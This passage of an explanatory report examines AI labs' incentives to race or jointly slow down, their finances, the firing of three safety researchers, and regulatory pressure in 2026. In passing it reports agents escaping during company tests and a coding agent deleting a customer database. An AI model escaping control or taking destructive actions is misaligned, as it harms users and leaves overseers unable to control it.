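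Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown that no company can risk starting alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race even if it knew the others would slow down. The companies describe a more hopeful situation, in which each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same.

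Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to a company, racing while its rival slows down is worth 3, both racing is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Slowing down is then the better choice if the company is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If it has four rivals and all of them must slow down, 90% confidence in each isn't enough, because the chance that all four do so is about 66% if their decisions are independent, just under the two-thirds it needs. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the company should race whatever it expects the others to do, and only an enforceable rule would stop it.

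Information therefore has a different effect when companies can make agreements. In the race model, it helps a team work out how much safety to give up, but a company considering a joint slowdown needs it to check that its rivals have really slowed. The tools requested in the letter would have to provide this evidence.

Companies also give up little by publicly supporting a slowdown until they have to act on it. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it urged an industry-wide pause. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have slowed its own research because of the letter.

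### The money at stake

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation that Hiscott and Hendrycks put at $1.5 trillion. Its filing disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, and the share sale would cover about 9% of them, so Anthropic needs to grow a great deal to pay for the rest.

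OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so the company spent about two dollars for each dollar it took in. The Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI describes itself as growing rapidly.

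If a new model would raise sales by 20%, a company of Anthropic's size would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue by delaying its release for three months. It might also permanently lose customers to a rival.

This evidence doesn't prove that money decided any particular question about safety. Nine months before its shares began trading, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it gave reasons that a non-profit in the same race might also have given. The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold nearly all the power over the company, so public shareholders couldn't simply vote for faster releases. The stronger pressure probably comes from the spending commitments, which the founders have to honour whatever their intentions. Revenue also pays for safety research. Internal records of managers weighing a safeguard against its cost would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

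### Disagreement inside the companies

Employees are sometimes the only people outside management who can see such decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is one person's judgement, though few people have worked at both.

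On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

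Both accounts could be partly true. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about who can pass on what, and a researcher can break such a rule for a good reason. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have punished a similar breach that didn't concern safety.

The dismissals may deter other staff from speaking up, whichever account is right. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. METR depends on employees to explain what its data mean and to point out what is missing. If they become afraid to talk, its reports will be less reliable, and readers may not notice.

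### Regulators, courts and customers

Rules that apply to every company avoid the problem that Anthropic described. If a regulator in the race model required a safety level of at least 0.9 from both teams, B's best possible score would be −0.4, and A could beat it with a safety level just below one. This outcome would be much safer than the one without the rule. If the rule applied only to A, B could be less careful and win with a safety level just below 0.8.

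Governments have begun to use powers of this kind:

| Pressure | What it has changed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US export controls | Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models for 19 days |
| US government request | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers have to publish safety frameworks and follow them |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | No court-ordered change |
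| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, with no known change to a release |

The US government has had the clearest effect on a release. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw it and another advanced model. Both returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the view that the result is a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims one.

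These interventions show that a government can stop a release within days. It is harder to tell whether the interventions made the models safer, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Checks before release also come too late for risks that arise while a company is using a model internally.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's promises more binding but doesn't stop it from weakening them. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 13 minutes of revenue for OpenAI. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to break an ambitious promise therefore has a legal reason to remove it first. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal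 obligations, so the law may not cover everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

California's lawsuit could cost OpenAI more. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A ruling in the state's favour would make developers more cautious about their tests. But a case like this can take years, and companies may replace their models several times before it ends.

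Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, so losing access to the European market would hurt a provider much more than the fine. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers the tests in which the companies' agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission couldn't act on some of the activity that caused the most trouble in 2026.

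The companies tightened their monitoring and testing after their incidents, before California sued. Fear of regulators may have contributed, but embarrassment and the wish to avoid another incident would be enough to explain the changes. The changes also cost fairly little compared with delaying a major model.

Customers can also push companies toward safety, because a business won't pay for an agent that often ruins its work. For example, Replit, whose business depended on restoring trust, added safeguards after its agent deleted a database. But customers mostly punish failures they can see, and they see little of a company's internal tests.
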